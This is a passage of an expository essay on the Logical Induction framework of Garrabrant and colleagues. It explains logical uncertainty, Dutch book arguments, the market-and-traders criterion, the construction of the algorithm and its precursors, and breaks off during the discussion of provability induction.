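# Logical induction as a model of reasoning without empirical feedback

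## Uncertainty about questions that thought alone could answer

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about something that follows from what one already knows and that enough thinking or computing could in principle settle. Someone who knows how to compute pi but has never computed its 87,653rd decimal digit is logically uncertain about that digit. So is a mathematician who suspects that a conjecture is true but has no proof. Probability theory was developed for coins, dice, measurements and other things that a reasoner has to observe, and it fits these mathematical cases badly. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, addresses this problem by defining what it takes to assign good probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them.

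The problem also arises in philosophy, much of which, like mathematics, is a priori reasoning (reasoning by thought alone, without new observations). Philosophers seldom get feedback, meaning any later event that shows whether an earlier belief was right, such as an observation, a finished computation or a proof.

Garrabrant and colleagues introduce the problem with a computer that has an input wire and an output wire. An observer may know exactly which program the computer runs and still be unable to predict the output. One possible reason is that an unseen coin toss set the input. Thinking can't reveal how the coin landed, so the observer has to look, and Bayes' theorem then gives a rule for revising probabilities. Another possible reason is that the observer hasn't worked the program through. For example, the program may report whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even. The observer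 can then remove the uncertainty by thinking longer about pi, without observing anything.

People deal with this sort of uncertainty all the time, seemingly well. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) gives the example of pi's 10^100th digit. Most people would give it a one in ten chance of being any particular numeral, although the digit is not random. Likewise, someone who has not yet tested a large number N for divisors can reasonably guess that it has a 1/ln N chance of being prime, or about 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100.

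### Why ordinary probability leaves no room for it

These sensible guesses break the laws of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives three laws for probabilities attached to sentences. No probability is negative. Every logical truth has probability 1. If two sentences are logically incompatible, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. A set of probabilities is coherent if it agrees with these laws and with the logical relations among the sentences.

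If A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). B can be true with A or without it, so P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A), and the last term can't be negative. This is reasonable for coins, since nobody should be more confident that the first two tosses landed heads than that the first one did. But let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7". If φ is true, then 1+1=2 implies φ, so a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of φ as of 1+1=2. If φ is false, the same argument applies to its negation, and φ gets probability 0. A coherent reasoner therefore can't give φ a probability of ten percent in either case.

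The statement 1+1=2 implies the true answer about a remote digit of pi, although the two seem unrelated, because the axioms of arithmetic already imply that answer. An axiom is a sentence that one adopts as a starting point. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. (Garrabrant and colleagues use a single rule, modus ponens, which lets one conclude "B" from "A" and "if A then B".) A theorem is a sentence with a proof, and the axioms refute a sentence if its negation is a theorem. The standard axioms for the whole numbers, known as Peano arithmetic, cover addition, multiplication and proof by mathematical induction. They are strong enough to prove the result of any computation that finishes, because one can turn a record of the computation into a proof, however long. They therefore prove the true answer about the digit,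 with or without 1+1=2 as an added premise, so anyone certain of the axioms must, to be coherent, be certain of the digit as well.

Some sentences are independent, meaning that the chosen axioms neither prove nor refute them. Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in its modern form, establishes that any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic and that a computer could list leaves some sentences independent. For example, if Peano arithmetic proves no falsehoods, it can neither prove nor refute the sentence expressing its own consistency, i.e. that no contradiction follows from its axioms. Independence is relative to the choice of axioms, so anyone who adds this sentence as an axiom can prove it in one line.

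A theorem that Yuan credits to the logician Haim Gaifman makes the contrast exact. A model of some axioms is a mathematical structure in which they are all true. Gaifman and Snir called models "worlds" in a 1982 paper. If an assignment of probabilities gives every axiom probability 1, it is coherent exactly when some probability distribution over models makes each sentence's probability the chance that the sentence is true in a randomly drawn model. Theorems are true in every model, so they get probability 1. Independent sentences are true in some models and false in others, so they can get any probability from 0 to 1. Oddly, a coherent reasoner who accepts Peano arithmetic may therefore doubt its consistency, which the axioms can never settle, but must be certain of a digit that a laptop could compute in a moment.

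### Dutch books and logical omniscience

The main reason to keep the laws of probability is an argument that the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statistician Bruno de Finetti developed in the 1920s and 1930s. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew 2020) presents the argument as starting from a link between confidence and betting. Someone with probability p in a claim should pay anything less than p dollars for a ticket worth one dollar if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. A person who gives 60% to rain tomorrow and also 60% to no rain will therefore pay 59 cents for a ticket on each, or 118 cents in total. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the person loses 18 cents whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and de Finetti proved that the probabilities immune to Dutch books are exactly the coherent ones.

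The argument applies equally to someone who simply doesn't know the digit. A person who gives 10% to the digit being a 7 gives 90% to its being something else, and will pay 89 cents for a ticket on "not a 7". If the digit is a 7, that ticket is worthless in every logically possible world, so the loss is certain. If it isn't, the bookie can sell them the opposite ticket for 9 cents, with the same result. The philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990 that, on de Finetti's formulation, the bookie needs to know only one logical fact that the bettor doesn't. To be safe from every such bet, a bettor must therefore be logically omniscient, meaning certain of every logical truth and of everything that follows from what they already accept. Pettigrew notes that a more recent argument, based on accuracy instead of money, has the same consequence, because for any incoherent set of probabilities, another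 set is closer to the truth in every logically possible world.

This standard seems wrong for actual people. Pettigrew's example is a first-year logic student who has just learned truth tables and has to determine whether the formula (((p → q) → p) → p) is always true. It is, but the student is not irrational to be unsure before filling in the table's four rows, or to grow more confident with each one. *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking, 1967) took up a related worry that the statistician Leonard Savage had raised. A person who must bet on a remote digit of pi can comply with the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize.

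Some philosophers defend omniscience as an ideal that limited reasoners should approach as best they can, and Pettigrew himself keeps the requirement for agents with no limits on computation or memory. But *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves that no computer can reach this ideal for arithmetic. Suppose a program could compute coherent probabilities for all arithmetical sentences, giving every theorem probability 1. One could then go through the sentences in order and, for each, keep either the sentence or its negation, choosing whichever the program first shows to have a positive probability in combination with everything kept so far. This would produce a consistent, computable list of axioms that settles every arithmetical sentence, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

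A program can output a series of guesses that converge on coherent probabilities. Mercier and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the construction doesn't indicate how close the guesses are at any given time. Garrabrant and colleagues also settle for convergence, and concede that their bounds on its speed are poor, but they aim for guesses that are good in specific ways long before they converge.

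### Earlier attempts to relax the standard

By 1950, the statistician I. J. Good had recognized that coherence requires omniscience, and he proposed a weaker version for limited reasoners. Gaifman (1964), in *Concerning measures in first order calculi*, instead studied full coherence. He assigned probabilities directly to the sentences of a formal language and gave the definition of coherence that Garrabrant and colleagues use. He also proposed that the probability of "every number has property F" should be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n numbers all have it. Mercier and colleagues show that coherent probabilities over arithmetic that meet this condition must assign certainty to every arithmetical truth, including those independent of the axioms.

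A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money in every logically possible world, but the person who accepts the bets may not be able to see that. In 1967, Hacking proposed considering the worlds that are "personally possible" instead. In Pettigrew's version, these are the worlds that the person has not yet ruled out by experience, reasoning or any other mental activity. Pettigrew gives an example with three sentences A, B and C, where C is "A or B". Someone who hasn't noticed how C is built must allow for all eight combinations of true and false, and then no assignment of probabilities is open to a Dutch book, even if P(C) is less than P(A). Noticing the structure removes four combinations, so P(C) must be at least as large as P(A) and P(B), and no larger than their sum. Learning that A and B can't both be true removes one more, and P(C) must then equal the sum.

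Daniel Garber built on this in 1983 to address a puzzle about evidence. Astronomers had known about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for it. If they were already certain of the anomaly, then by Bayes' theorem it could not raise the probability of the new theory, but physicists rightly took it as strong support. Garber gave the statement "the theory entails the evidence" its own probability, so that physicists could gain support for the theory by learning this logical fact.

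In a comment on Yuan's article, the philosopher David Corfield applies the same idea to mathematics. Suppose someone derives a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off, and is 50% confident in it. Setting the height to zero should give the area of a flat ring, which is already known. A correct formula is certain to pass this check. If there is also a 10% chance that the formula is wrong but passes anyway, the total chance of passing is 60%, and a pass raises the probability that the formula is correct to 0.5/0.6, or about 83%.

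This reasoning is believable, but it doesn't explain where the 50% and the 10% come from. Garrabrant and colleagues make this complaint about the earlier proposals generally. Relaxing coherence until someone has proved an implication leaves open what the probabilities should be before then. In Hacking's scheme, for example, a person who hasn't computed a digit of pi can assign a 99% probability to its being a 7 just as rationally as 10%.

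Garrabrant and colleagues also count worlds that haven't been refuted, but they limit the bookie and let the betting go on forever. Very roughly, their logical induction criterion says that no betting strategy a computer can work out quickly should make unlimited profits from the reasoner's probabilities while risking only a limited amount. A reasoner no longer fails just because the bookie knows one digit that the reasoner doesn't. But a reasoner who keeps giving 99% to a 7 for every digit does fail, because the simple strategy of betting against every 7 keeps making money as the digits come in.

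### When the answer never comes

Logical induction still has to receive the digits, though. How far the theory can guide a priori reasoning in general depends on what happens when the digits don't arrive, or when nothing like them exists.

Bets on a digit of pi can be settled once someone computes it, but the consistency of Peano arithmetic can never be proved from the axioms of Peano arithmetic. Decisions can also leave beliefs untested. A person who turns down a job never finds out how it would have gone, so a mistaken belief about the job can survive indefinitely, and may even be the reason they rejected it. Other questions have no agreed formulation. Mathematicians wondered which problems a mechanical procedure can solve before anyone had precisely defined a mechanical procedure, so they had no formal sentence to which they could attach a probability. Many philosophical questions also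 seem to lack an agreed formulation, and some also seem to lack any test.

Logical induction most obviously applies to questions whose answers eventually arrive, but there is some reason to hope that it also supplies standards for questions whose answers never do. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their criterion to meet just two requirements, that a computer can carry out the method and that no efficient strategy can exploit it, and it turned out to imply ten further properties that philosophers and logicians had asked for. One of these concerns sentences on which no bet ever settles. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the theory, states that the probability of an independent sentence converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. One reasoner could therefore end up at 2% and another at 98%,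 and both could satisfy the criterion. If people care about the sentence, they will want to know whether anything favors one of these probabilities over the other.

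## How a logical inductor sets its probabilities

The requirements of the logical induction criterion depend on who may bet against the reasoner and how bets are valued while the answer is still unknown. Garrabrant and colleagues define both, then give an algorithm that meets the criterion.

### Prices, proofs and plausible worlds

Each day, the reasoner gives every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of Peano arithmetic, a price that is a fraction between 0 and 1. This price is both the reasoner's probability for the sentence and the cost in dollars of a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner has to buy and sell shares at that price. A market is a computable sequence of these daily price lists.

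Garrabrant and colleagues picture someone filling in a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence and a new column every day. The spreadsheet separates what the reasoner believes now from what they could work out later. Most people know immediately that 1+1+1+1 is even, but they have to count to tell whether a much longer sum of ones is even. Today's column already contains a probability, good or bad, that the longer sum is even, and counting can improve only later columns.

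Answers come from the deductive process, a computable procedure that outputs a finite list of sentences each day and never removes a sentence once it is listed. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. Another example would be a public database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs.

Garrabrant and colleagues call this a "rather barren" notion of deduction, because the definition doesn't involve proof. The sentences could equally describe the pixels in a webcam's image, and the same method would then learn to predict those pixels. The theory therefore isn't limited to mathematics, but it does need a formal language and a source that adds new answers and never withdraws old ones. Philosophy has no obvious source like this, since philosophers often abandon positions that earlier philosophers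 regarded as established.

A world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on a given day if it follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and assigns true to every sentence the deductive process has listed so far. This test considers only the form of sentences, so it always rules out a world in which a sentence and its negation are both true. A world in which the 87,653rd digit of pi is both a 7 and an 8 is also impossible, but it stays plausible until the process lists something that conflicts with it, because noticing the problem takes some arithmetic. Even "every number is even" and "7 is even" count as unrelated until the process lists that the first implies the second.

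The test is deliberately weak, so that a computer can apply it without anyone knowing which worlds are really possible. For any finite set of sentences, the computer can run through every combination of true and false and discard those that conflict with the list. Hacking's "personally possible" worlds had a similar role in 1967, but he relied on each person's reasoning to rule worlds out, whereas here a fixed public list does so.

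### What it takes to exploit a market

A trader is a strategy that places an order each day. An order to buy three shares of φ at 40 cents and sell two shares of ψ at 30 cents costs a net 60 cents. Traders may sell shares they don't own, but then owe $1 per share if the sentence is true. The size of an order can be a formula that depends on prices up to and including that day's. For example, the number of φ shares a trader buys can be the amount by which ψ's price exceeds φ's. Every order is fair at that day's prices, so a trader gets ahead only when its shares are worth more or less in the plausible worlds than their market price.

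One example trader in the paper compares the price of φ with the price of "not not φ", then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one. The number of shares it trades equals the price gap in dollars. If φ costs 40 cents and "not not φ" costs 50 cents, the trader buys a tenth of a share of φ for 4 cents and sells a tenth of a share of "not not φ" for 5 cents. The two sentences are either both true or both false in every plausible world, so the holdings cancel and the trader keeps a cent. This works whatever φ means and whether or not anyone ever proves it. If the gap stays at 10 cents, the trader earns a cent every day forever.

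A market that closes the gap slowly can also be exploited. Suppose the gap on day n is 1/n dollars. The trader then earns 1/n² dollars on day n, which adds up to less than $1.65 in total. But a second trader that multiplies each of these orders by n earns 1/n dollars on day n, also without risk, and its total earnings grow without limit.

Garrabrant and colleagues define exploitation by valuing a trader's cash and shares each day in every world that is plausible on that day. The trader exploits the market if these values, across all days and plausible worlds, are bounded below but not above. Such a trader makes unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

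"Logical Induction" gives the example of a market that always prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents, and a trader that buys one share every day. Suppose the deductive process first lists "1+1=2" on day 10. Through day 9, the sentence is still false in some plausible worlds, where the trader's net worth falls as low as -$4.50. From day 10 onwards, each share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader's net worth is $5 on day 10 and rises by 50 cents a day after that. The trader exploits the market because its net worth never falls below -$4.50 and grows without limit.

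The floor on losses keeps gambling from counting as exploitation. A trader might pay 50 cents every day for a share in a sentence that the process never settles. Some plausible world always makes the sentence false, and the trader's losses in that world grow without limit. The trader therefore doesn't exploit the market, though it may be rich in other plausible worlds.

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A logical inductor is any computable sequence of prices that meets this condition. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026), a survey for mathematicians, gives the example of a program that has read another program's source code but can't yet prove whether the other will cooperate. A logical inductor would give the first program a probability to act on in the meantime.

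*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) describes the criterion as a precise version of the efficient market hypothesis, the idea in economics that investors can't reliably beat the market because prices already reflect the available information. In a logical inductor, that information is whatever a fast program can extract from the prices and the sentences.

The definition has two limitations as a standard for reasoning. It rules out unlimited losses but allows any finite loss, so a logical inductor may have absurd prices on any finite number of days. It also relies entirely on the deductive process. If the process ever lists a contradiction, no world is plausible from then on, so no trader's valuations can keep growing and every market meets the definition.

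### Why traders must be continuous and fast

A trader's order must vary continuously with the prices, meaning that a small enough change in price causes only a small change in the order. This is required because the algorithm sets each day's prices by anticipating the traders' orders, which depend on those same prices. Without continuity, there might be no prices that work.

Let χ be a sentence that is true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents. Arithmetic can express such sentences because it can describe the program that computes the prices. Whatever price the reasoner sets, a trader can profit by buying a share of χ if the price is below 50 cents and selling one otherwise. At 49 cents, it buys a share that turns out to be worth $1, and at 50 cents, it sells a share that turns out to be worth nothing.

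A continuous trader can't switch abruptly from buying to selling as the price changes. If it buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 cents, it does neither at some price in between, and the reasoner can choose that price. Garrabrant and colleagues compare continuity to seeing prices with limited precision, since there is always some difference too small for the trader to react to.

The traders must also be efficiently computable, meaning that the number of steps each needs to work out its order on day n is at most some polynomial in n, such as n² or n¹⁰. No computable market could meet the criterion if traders had enough time to simulate it. Such a trader could run the market's own program, find out today's price for χ in advance, and place a fixed order to buy or sell accordingly. Since the order wouldn't depend on the listed price, it would satisfy the continuity rule. By waiting for each bet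 to settle before making the next one, the trader would keep its risk small and win at least 50 cents each time.

A fast trader can still have the 87,653rd digit of pi built into its program, but it can earn only a limited amount from a logical inductor by trading on that one fact. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the computer scientist Scott Aaronson with partly inspiring their approach. He argued in 2013 that questions about logical uncertainty can't be answered without considering the computing resources required.

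The polynomial-time limit is a choice of convenience. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a stricter limit, such as a number of steps proportional to n, would give inductors that detect fewer patterns but run faster. The choice matters to anyone who treats the criterion as a standard of rationality, because the standard changes with the limit.

### Finding prices that no trader can beat

A logical inductor is a computable market that infinitely many traders can't exploit, even though they all react to its prices. An example with one sentence and two traders shows the basic idea. Let p be the price. One trader orders 3(0.8 - p) shares and the other orders 0.4 - p, where a negative order means selling. At a price of 0.5, the first trader buys 0.9 shares and the second sells only 0.1, so the price is too low. The orders add up to 2.8 - 4p, so the market sets the price at 0.7, where the total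 is zero.

At 70 cents the first trader buys 0.3 shares and the second sells 0.3 shares. They have in effect bet against each other, so the reasoner in the middle can't lose. The first trader gains 9 cents from the second if the sentence is true and loses 21 cents to the second if it is false. The price is an average of the traders' estimates, 0.8 and 0.4, with three times as much weight on the first trader, who bets three times as heavily.

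Garrabrant and colleagues extend this to every sentence and every efficiently computable trader with three subroutines, called MarketMaker, Budgeter and TradingFirm.

**MarketMaker** sets prices for a single trader, who may trade many sentences at once and whose order for one sentence may depend on the price of another. If the day's order involves k sentences, their prices form a point in a k-dimensional cube. Consider the rule "add the number of shares ordered to each price, but never go above 1 or below 0". This rule sends every point in the cube to a point in the cube, and it is continuous because the trader is continuous. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, any such rule leaves at least one point unchanged.

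At that point, for each sentence, the trader either orders nothing, buys at a price of $1, or sells at a price of $0. Buying at $1 cannot make a profit because the purchase is worth at most $1, and selling at $0 cannot because the trader receives nothing in return. The trader therefore gains nothing in any world, plausible or not.

Brouwer's theorem doesn't show where the fixed point is, and the point's coordinates may not be fractions. MarketMaker therefore tries lists of fractional prices until it finds one at which the trader could gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n. The limit is 50 cents on the first day and 25 cents on the second, and the total stays below a dollar however many days pass. The search always ends, because any prices close enough to the fixed point meet the limit.

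The remaining task is to combine all the traders into one, so that MarketMaker can set prices that none of them can exploit. Simply adding up their orders would not work, because one trader's unlimited losses could cancel another's unlimited profits.

**Budgeter** prevents this by limiting how much a trader can lose. Suppose the limit is $5 and the trader is already down $4 in some plausible world. If its next order could lose another $2 in that world, Budgeter halves the order so that the trader can lose only the remaining $1. Once a trader has lost its whole limit in some plausible world, Budgeter stops it from trading. A trader that exploits the market can lose only a bounded amount, so a high enough limit never interferes with it.

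**TradingFirm** adds the traders together. No program can directly pick out the programs that always finish in time, so TradingFirm lists all efficiently computable traders by pairing every program with every polynomial. It runs each program for as many steps as the paired polynomial allows, and enters an empty order if the program hasn't produced a valid one by then.

On day n, TradingFirm uses the first n traders on its list. Nobody knows in advance which spending limit a trader needs, so it runs a copy of each trader with every limit of 1, 2, 3 dollars and so on. It scales down the copy of trader number k with a limit of b dollars by a factor of 2^(k+b). The factors shrink so quickly that all the copies together can never lose more than $2. (There are infinitely many copies, but a computer can still add up their orders. On any given day, limits above a certain size make no difference,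 so those copies all place the same order.)

Each day, the full algorithm first runs TradingFirm, which produces one combined order that depends on the day's prices. It then runs MarketMaker, which finds prices at which this order gains almost nothing.

Suppose that some efficiently computable trader exploited the market. One of its copies, with a high enough spending limit, would exploit it too. TradingFirm would receive a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited profits and lose at most $2 on all the other copies combined, so its profits would also be unlimited. But MarketMaker sets prices so that TradingFirm never gains more than a dollar, so no such trader can exist.

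The fraction may be tiny. If the trader is number 20 on the list and needs a limit of $10, TradingFirm scales its trades down by a factor of about a billion. The argument then rules out only profits of more than about three billion dollars. The guarantee still holds, but it gives little assurance that the probabilities will be good soon.

MarketMaker doesn't use the output of the deductive process, which affects prices mainly through Budgeter. Budgeter revalues every trader's holdings as worlds become implausible. Traders who bet badly lose their capacity to trade, while those who bet well can place larger orders and move prices further towards their own estimates. A sentence that no trader has traded gets a price of zero, and so does its negation. These prices are incoherent, but they can't last, because any trader can make an easy profit by buying both.

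The algorithm starts out with no understanding of the sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues describe its input from a theorem prover as a stream of items such as "#92305 or #19666 is true" and "#8517 is false". It has to learn everything else about arithmetic from which traders make money. This makes it general, but it doesn't produce reasons that a person could follow. In their shorter 2017 account, they concede that the way their algorithm updates its beliefs "is not very transparent", and they leave open whether someone could find more principled rules for individual updates. A philosopher who asks why a probability rose would usually want more of an explanation than that the traders who favored it had more money.

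### Precursors: Solomonoff induction and defensive forecasting

Garrabrant and colleagues call their method a "Solomonoff-style approach". In 1964, Ray Solomonoff described an ideal way to predict a sequence of observations, such as a string of 0s and 1s. His predictor starts with every computable hypothesis about the sequence, gives simpler ones more weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' theorem as the observations arrive. It does as well as any computable predictor, apart from a limited amount of error. But no computer can implement it, because that would require running every program, including those that never finish.

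Like Solomonoff's method, logical induction combines the output of a vast collection of programs and gives the most weight to those early in the list. It is computable because its traders have limited running time, though Solomonoff's method also becomes computable if its programs are limited in this way. More importantly, each of Solomonoff's hypotheses must predict the whole sequence by itself, whereas a trader can specialize in a single kind of mistake, as the double-negation trader does. It takes the traders' combined probabilities as input and earns money by correcting them.

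Solomonoff's predictor also can't be adapted to arithmetic in the obvious way, by listing all sentences in order and treating their truth values as the sequence. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that it gives a total probability of zero to the truth assignments that agree with Peano arithmetic. As more theorems were proved, the predictor would be updating on events to which it had given probabilities ever closer to zero. A logical inductor gives these assignments a positive total probability in the limit. On ordinary sequences, its limiting probabilities are always at least a fixed fraction of Solomonoff's.

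Before logical induction, *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) showed how to set a price at which a known bettor can't win. It describes a game with three players. Each round, Skeptic announces a continuous function that gives his bet at each possible probability. Forecaster then announces a probability, and Reality reveals whether the event happened. If Skeptic would bet nothing at some probability, Forecaster chooses it. If Skeptic would always bet on the event, Forecaster announces 1, and if he would always bet against it, Forecaster announces 0. Skeptic's capital then never grows, whatever Reality does.

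This is MarketMaker applied to a single sentence. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* extends the result to many dimensions. Its proof similarly shows that there is either a point where Skeptic's bet is zero or a point on the boundary where the bet can't make money. *Predictions as statements and decisions* traces the idea further back, to Levin's lemma about tests of randomness and a version that Takemura obtained in 2004.

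Vovk and his co-authors had also considered a problem similar to the one posed by the sentence χ. The statistician Philip Dawid pointed out that no forecaster can be well calibrated if an event happens exactly when its forecast probability is below 50%, because events with forecasts below 50% then always happen and the others never do. Vovk and colleagues show that a defensive forecaster in this situation gives forecasts ever closer to 50%. The forecasts are still biased on either side of 50%, but nobody who reads them with limited precision can detect the bias.

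In a test on 1,000 random bits, the defensive forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of a standard rule that uses the frequency of ones so far. When 1,000 zeros followed, the defensive forecasts fell fairly quickly, and when 1,000 ones came after that, they rose again but paused around 50%.

*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025), a tutorial on these methods, describes the predictions as coming from "correcting past mistakes" and not from insight into the future. This can be a weakness, because the forecasts are only as good as the bettor who tests them. Vovk and colleagues give the example of a Skeptic who checks only whether the average forecast matches the average outcome. Forecaster can pass this test with useless forecasts, by announcing 100% whenever past forecasts have been too low overall and 0% whenever they have been too high.

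Logical induction tests its prices against every efficiently computable trader. In the 2005 game, Reality settles each bet before the next round, but a logical inductor takes bets on all sentences at once, and some settle late or never. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore need plausible worlds and spending limits.

### What the method achieves and what it doesn't

There is no agreed test of good reasoning under logical uncertainty, so Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 desiderata, or desirable properties, mostly from earlier work by philosophers, logicians and statisticians. They claim their algorithm satisfies the first 12.

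| | Desideratum | What it asks for | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computable approximability | A computer can carry out the method | Yes |
| 2 | Coherence in the limit | With unlimited time, the probabilities become coherent | Yes |
| 3 | Approximate coherence | Probabilities respect logical relations, such as two sentences excluding each other, before there is a proof of either sentence | Yes |
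| 4 | Learning of statistical patterns | Without better information, probabilities match how often similar claims are true | Yes |
| 5 | Calibration | About 30% of the claims with probability 30% are true | Yes |
| 6 | Non-dogmatism | No extreme probabilities without proof | Yes |
| 7 | Uniform non-dogmatism | Any consistent set of axioms that a computer can list has some chance of being true as a whole | Yes |
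| 8 | Universal inductivity | With unlimited time, predictions of sequences match Solomonoff's, up to a constant factor | Yes |
| 9 | Approximate Bayesianism | Conditional probabilities roughly obey Bayes' theorem | Yes |
| 10 | Introspection | The reasoner knows what it believes | Yes |
| 11 | Self-trust | The reasoner expects its later beliefs to be more accurate | Yes |
| 12 | Approximate inexploitability | Nobody can run a Dutch book against the reasoner in practice | Yes |
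| 13 | Gaifman inductivity | Belief in "every number has property F" approaches certainty as the reasoner sees all the examples | No |
| 14 | Efficiency | The method runs fast enough to use | No |
| 15 | Decision rationality | The reasoner can concentrate on the claims that matter for a decision | No |
| 16 | Counterpossible questions | Sensible answers about what would follow if a falsehood of mathematics were true | Unclear |
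| 17 | Use of old evidence | A new theory gains support from facts already known | Unclear |

The algorithm is designed to satisfy only properties 1 and 12, and the other ten follow. This is impressive because some of them had seemed hard to combine. According to MIRI's *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the theory, researchers there already had simple algorithms that respected logical relations (property 3) and others that learned statistical patterns (property 4), but the two kinds seemed incompatible. Garrabrant arrived at logical induction while trying to get both properties at once.

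Garrabrant and colleagues take the result as evidence that the criterion captures part of what good reasoning about logic is, just as the Dutch book argument supports probability theory by deriving many sensible rules from one requirement. They also admit that there is "ample room to disagree" about how well the algorithm satisfies some items, because several of the properties hold only in the limit or with errors that shrink slowly. For example, non-dogmatism allows the probability of an unproved sentence to be exactly zero on a particular day, as long as it doesn't converge to zero when the sentence is independent. Someone who thinks that a reasonable person should never be certain without proof, even for a day, would not consider number 6 satisfied.

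Number 13 fails for a different reason. No computable method can satisfy both it and coherence in the limit, and Garrabrant and colleagues chose to keep computability.

The last two are open. Before 1994, a mathematician could say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, certain unusual elliptic curves would exist. Now that the theorem has been proved, strict logic allows any answer about what would follow if it were false, although the old answer still seems best. A logical inductor probably gives reasonable answers to such questions while the proof is far off, but no theorem guarantees this. As for old evidence, a logical inductor gets better at finding patterns in facts it has already seen. But it finds new theories by going through all fast programs in turn, which is not much like how Einstein came to explain Mercury's orbit.

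Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge the failures on numbers 14 and 15, writing that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". MarketMaker finds its prices by trial and error among all possible lists of fractions, and the running time depends on the order in which the traders are listed. There is also no way to focus the algorithm's computation on a particular question, so someone who cares about Goldbach's conjecture has to wait while it works on everything.

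"Logical Induction" expresses the hope that someone will make the method usable, as happened with Solomonoff's theory, whose basic recipe of rewarding accurate experts and penalizing complicated ones is now common in machine learning. One could restrict the traders to very simple ones in a narrow field and use standard optimization methods to look for approximately stable prices. This approach had not been tested when the paper appeared in 2016. According to the paper, logical inductors should already be useful in theoretical work as a replacement for the logically omniscient reasoners used in game theory and economics.

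## Digits of pi: questions a computation will answer later

Logical induction works best on questions that a long computation will eventually settle. Garrabrant and colleagues' main example is a sequence of sentences about pi, in which sentence n states that the Ack(n,n)th digit is a 7. Ack is the Ackermann function, which takes a few lines to define but grows extremely fast. On its usual definition, the first three sentences are about the 3rd, 7th and 61st digits, none of which is a 7. The fourth is about a digit whose position, written out in full, would not fit in the observable universe.

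The sentence is short because it contains the definition of Ack, not the value. Peano arithmetic proves or refutes every sentence in the sequence, so the deductive process will eventually list every answer. But for all but the first few sentences, the answer comes long after day n, and the reasoner needs a probability to use until then.

In slides for a talk on the theory, Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate how a probability should change with thinking time. They ask whether the tenth digit of the square root of 10 is a 7, and suggest a probability of 10% after a minute, 1% after a day and 0% with unlimited time. They say 50% would be a worse initial probability than 10%, and ask for a principled theory that implies this.

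### What it means to learn in a timely manner

A simple program can eventually give every theorem probability 1. It starts every sentence at probability 0, searches through all possible proofs, and changes a sentence's probability to 1 when it finds a proof. But the probabilities are useless until the program finds the proofs.

Garrabrant and colleagues therefore look at the price of sentence n on day n, which lies on the diagonal of their imaginary spreadsheet. A reasoner assigns probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃, ... to a sequence of sentences "in a timely manner" if the gap between the price of sentence n on day n and pₙ shrinks to zero as n grows. This means that for any margin of error, there is a day N after which every price on the diagonal is within that margin of the corresponding pₙ. N can be extremely large, so the definition does not limit the error in the price of any one sentence on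 any one day.

A good reasoner might be expected to learn faster than one sentence a day, and a logical inductor can, even though the test checks sentence n on day n. The theorems apply to every sequence that a fast program can write down, including the sequence of sentences 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. A logical inductor that learns a pattern in a timely manner therefore also learns, eventually, to assign the right probability to sentence n² by day n.

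Two further theorems relate the price of sentence n on day n to its later prices. If the final prices in a sequence follow a pattern a fast program can compute, then the price of sentence n stays close to that pattern from day n onwards, with an error that shrinks as n grows. And if the reasoner will always raise sentence n to at least some probability later, it learns to do so by day n. Otherwise, a trader could keep buying on day n and selling later at the higher price. So if each sentence about an Ackermann digit will spend a long time at 10% before the digit is computed, its price will already be near 10% on day n. These theorems don't yet explain why 10% is the right number.

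### Trusting a source before checking it

In the simplest patterns, every sentence is true. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms can't prove this in general. For any particular input n, one can still prove it by running the program, so every sentence of the form "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n" is a theorem. Each sentence is easy to write down, but running the program to prove it may take an enormous amount of time.

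Garrabrant and colleagues' provability induction theorem covers such cases. If a fast program can generate a sequence of theorems, the probability that a logical inductor assigns to theorem n on day n converges to 1, however long the proofs are, and it converges to 0 if the sentences are all refutable instead.

To see why, suppose the price of theorem n on day n is below 90 cents infinitely often. A trader can buy one share the first time this happens and wait for the deductive process to prove the sentence. The share is then worth $1 in every plausible world, and the trader has gained at least 10 cents. It then repeats this with the next price below 90 cents. It never has more than 90 cents at risk, but it makes this profit infinitely many times, so it exploits the market. The waits may be billions of years long, but this doesn't matter because the criterion concerns an endless series of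 days.

(The trader has to work quickly, so it can't always tell at once that a proof has arrived. In the full proof, it spends a limited number of steps each day checking its old bets. It may notice a proof late, but it never treats an open sentence as proved.)

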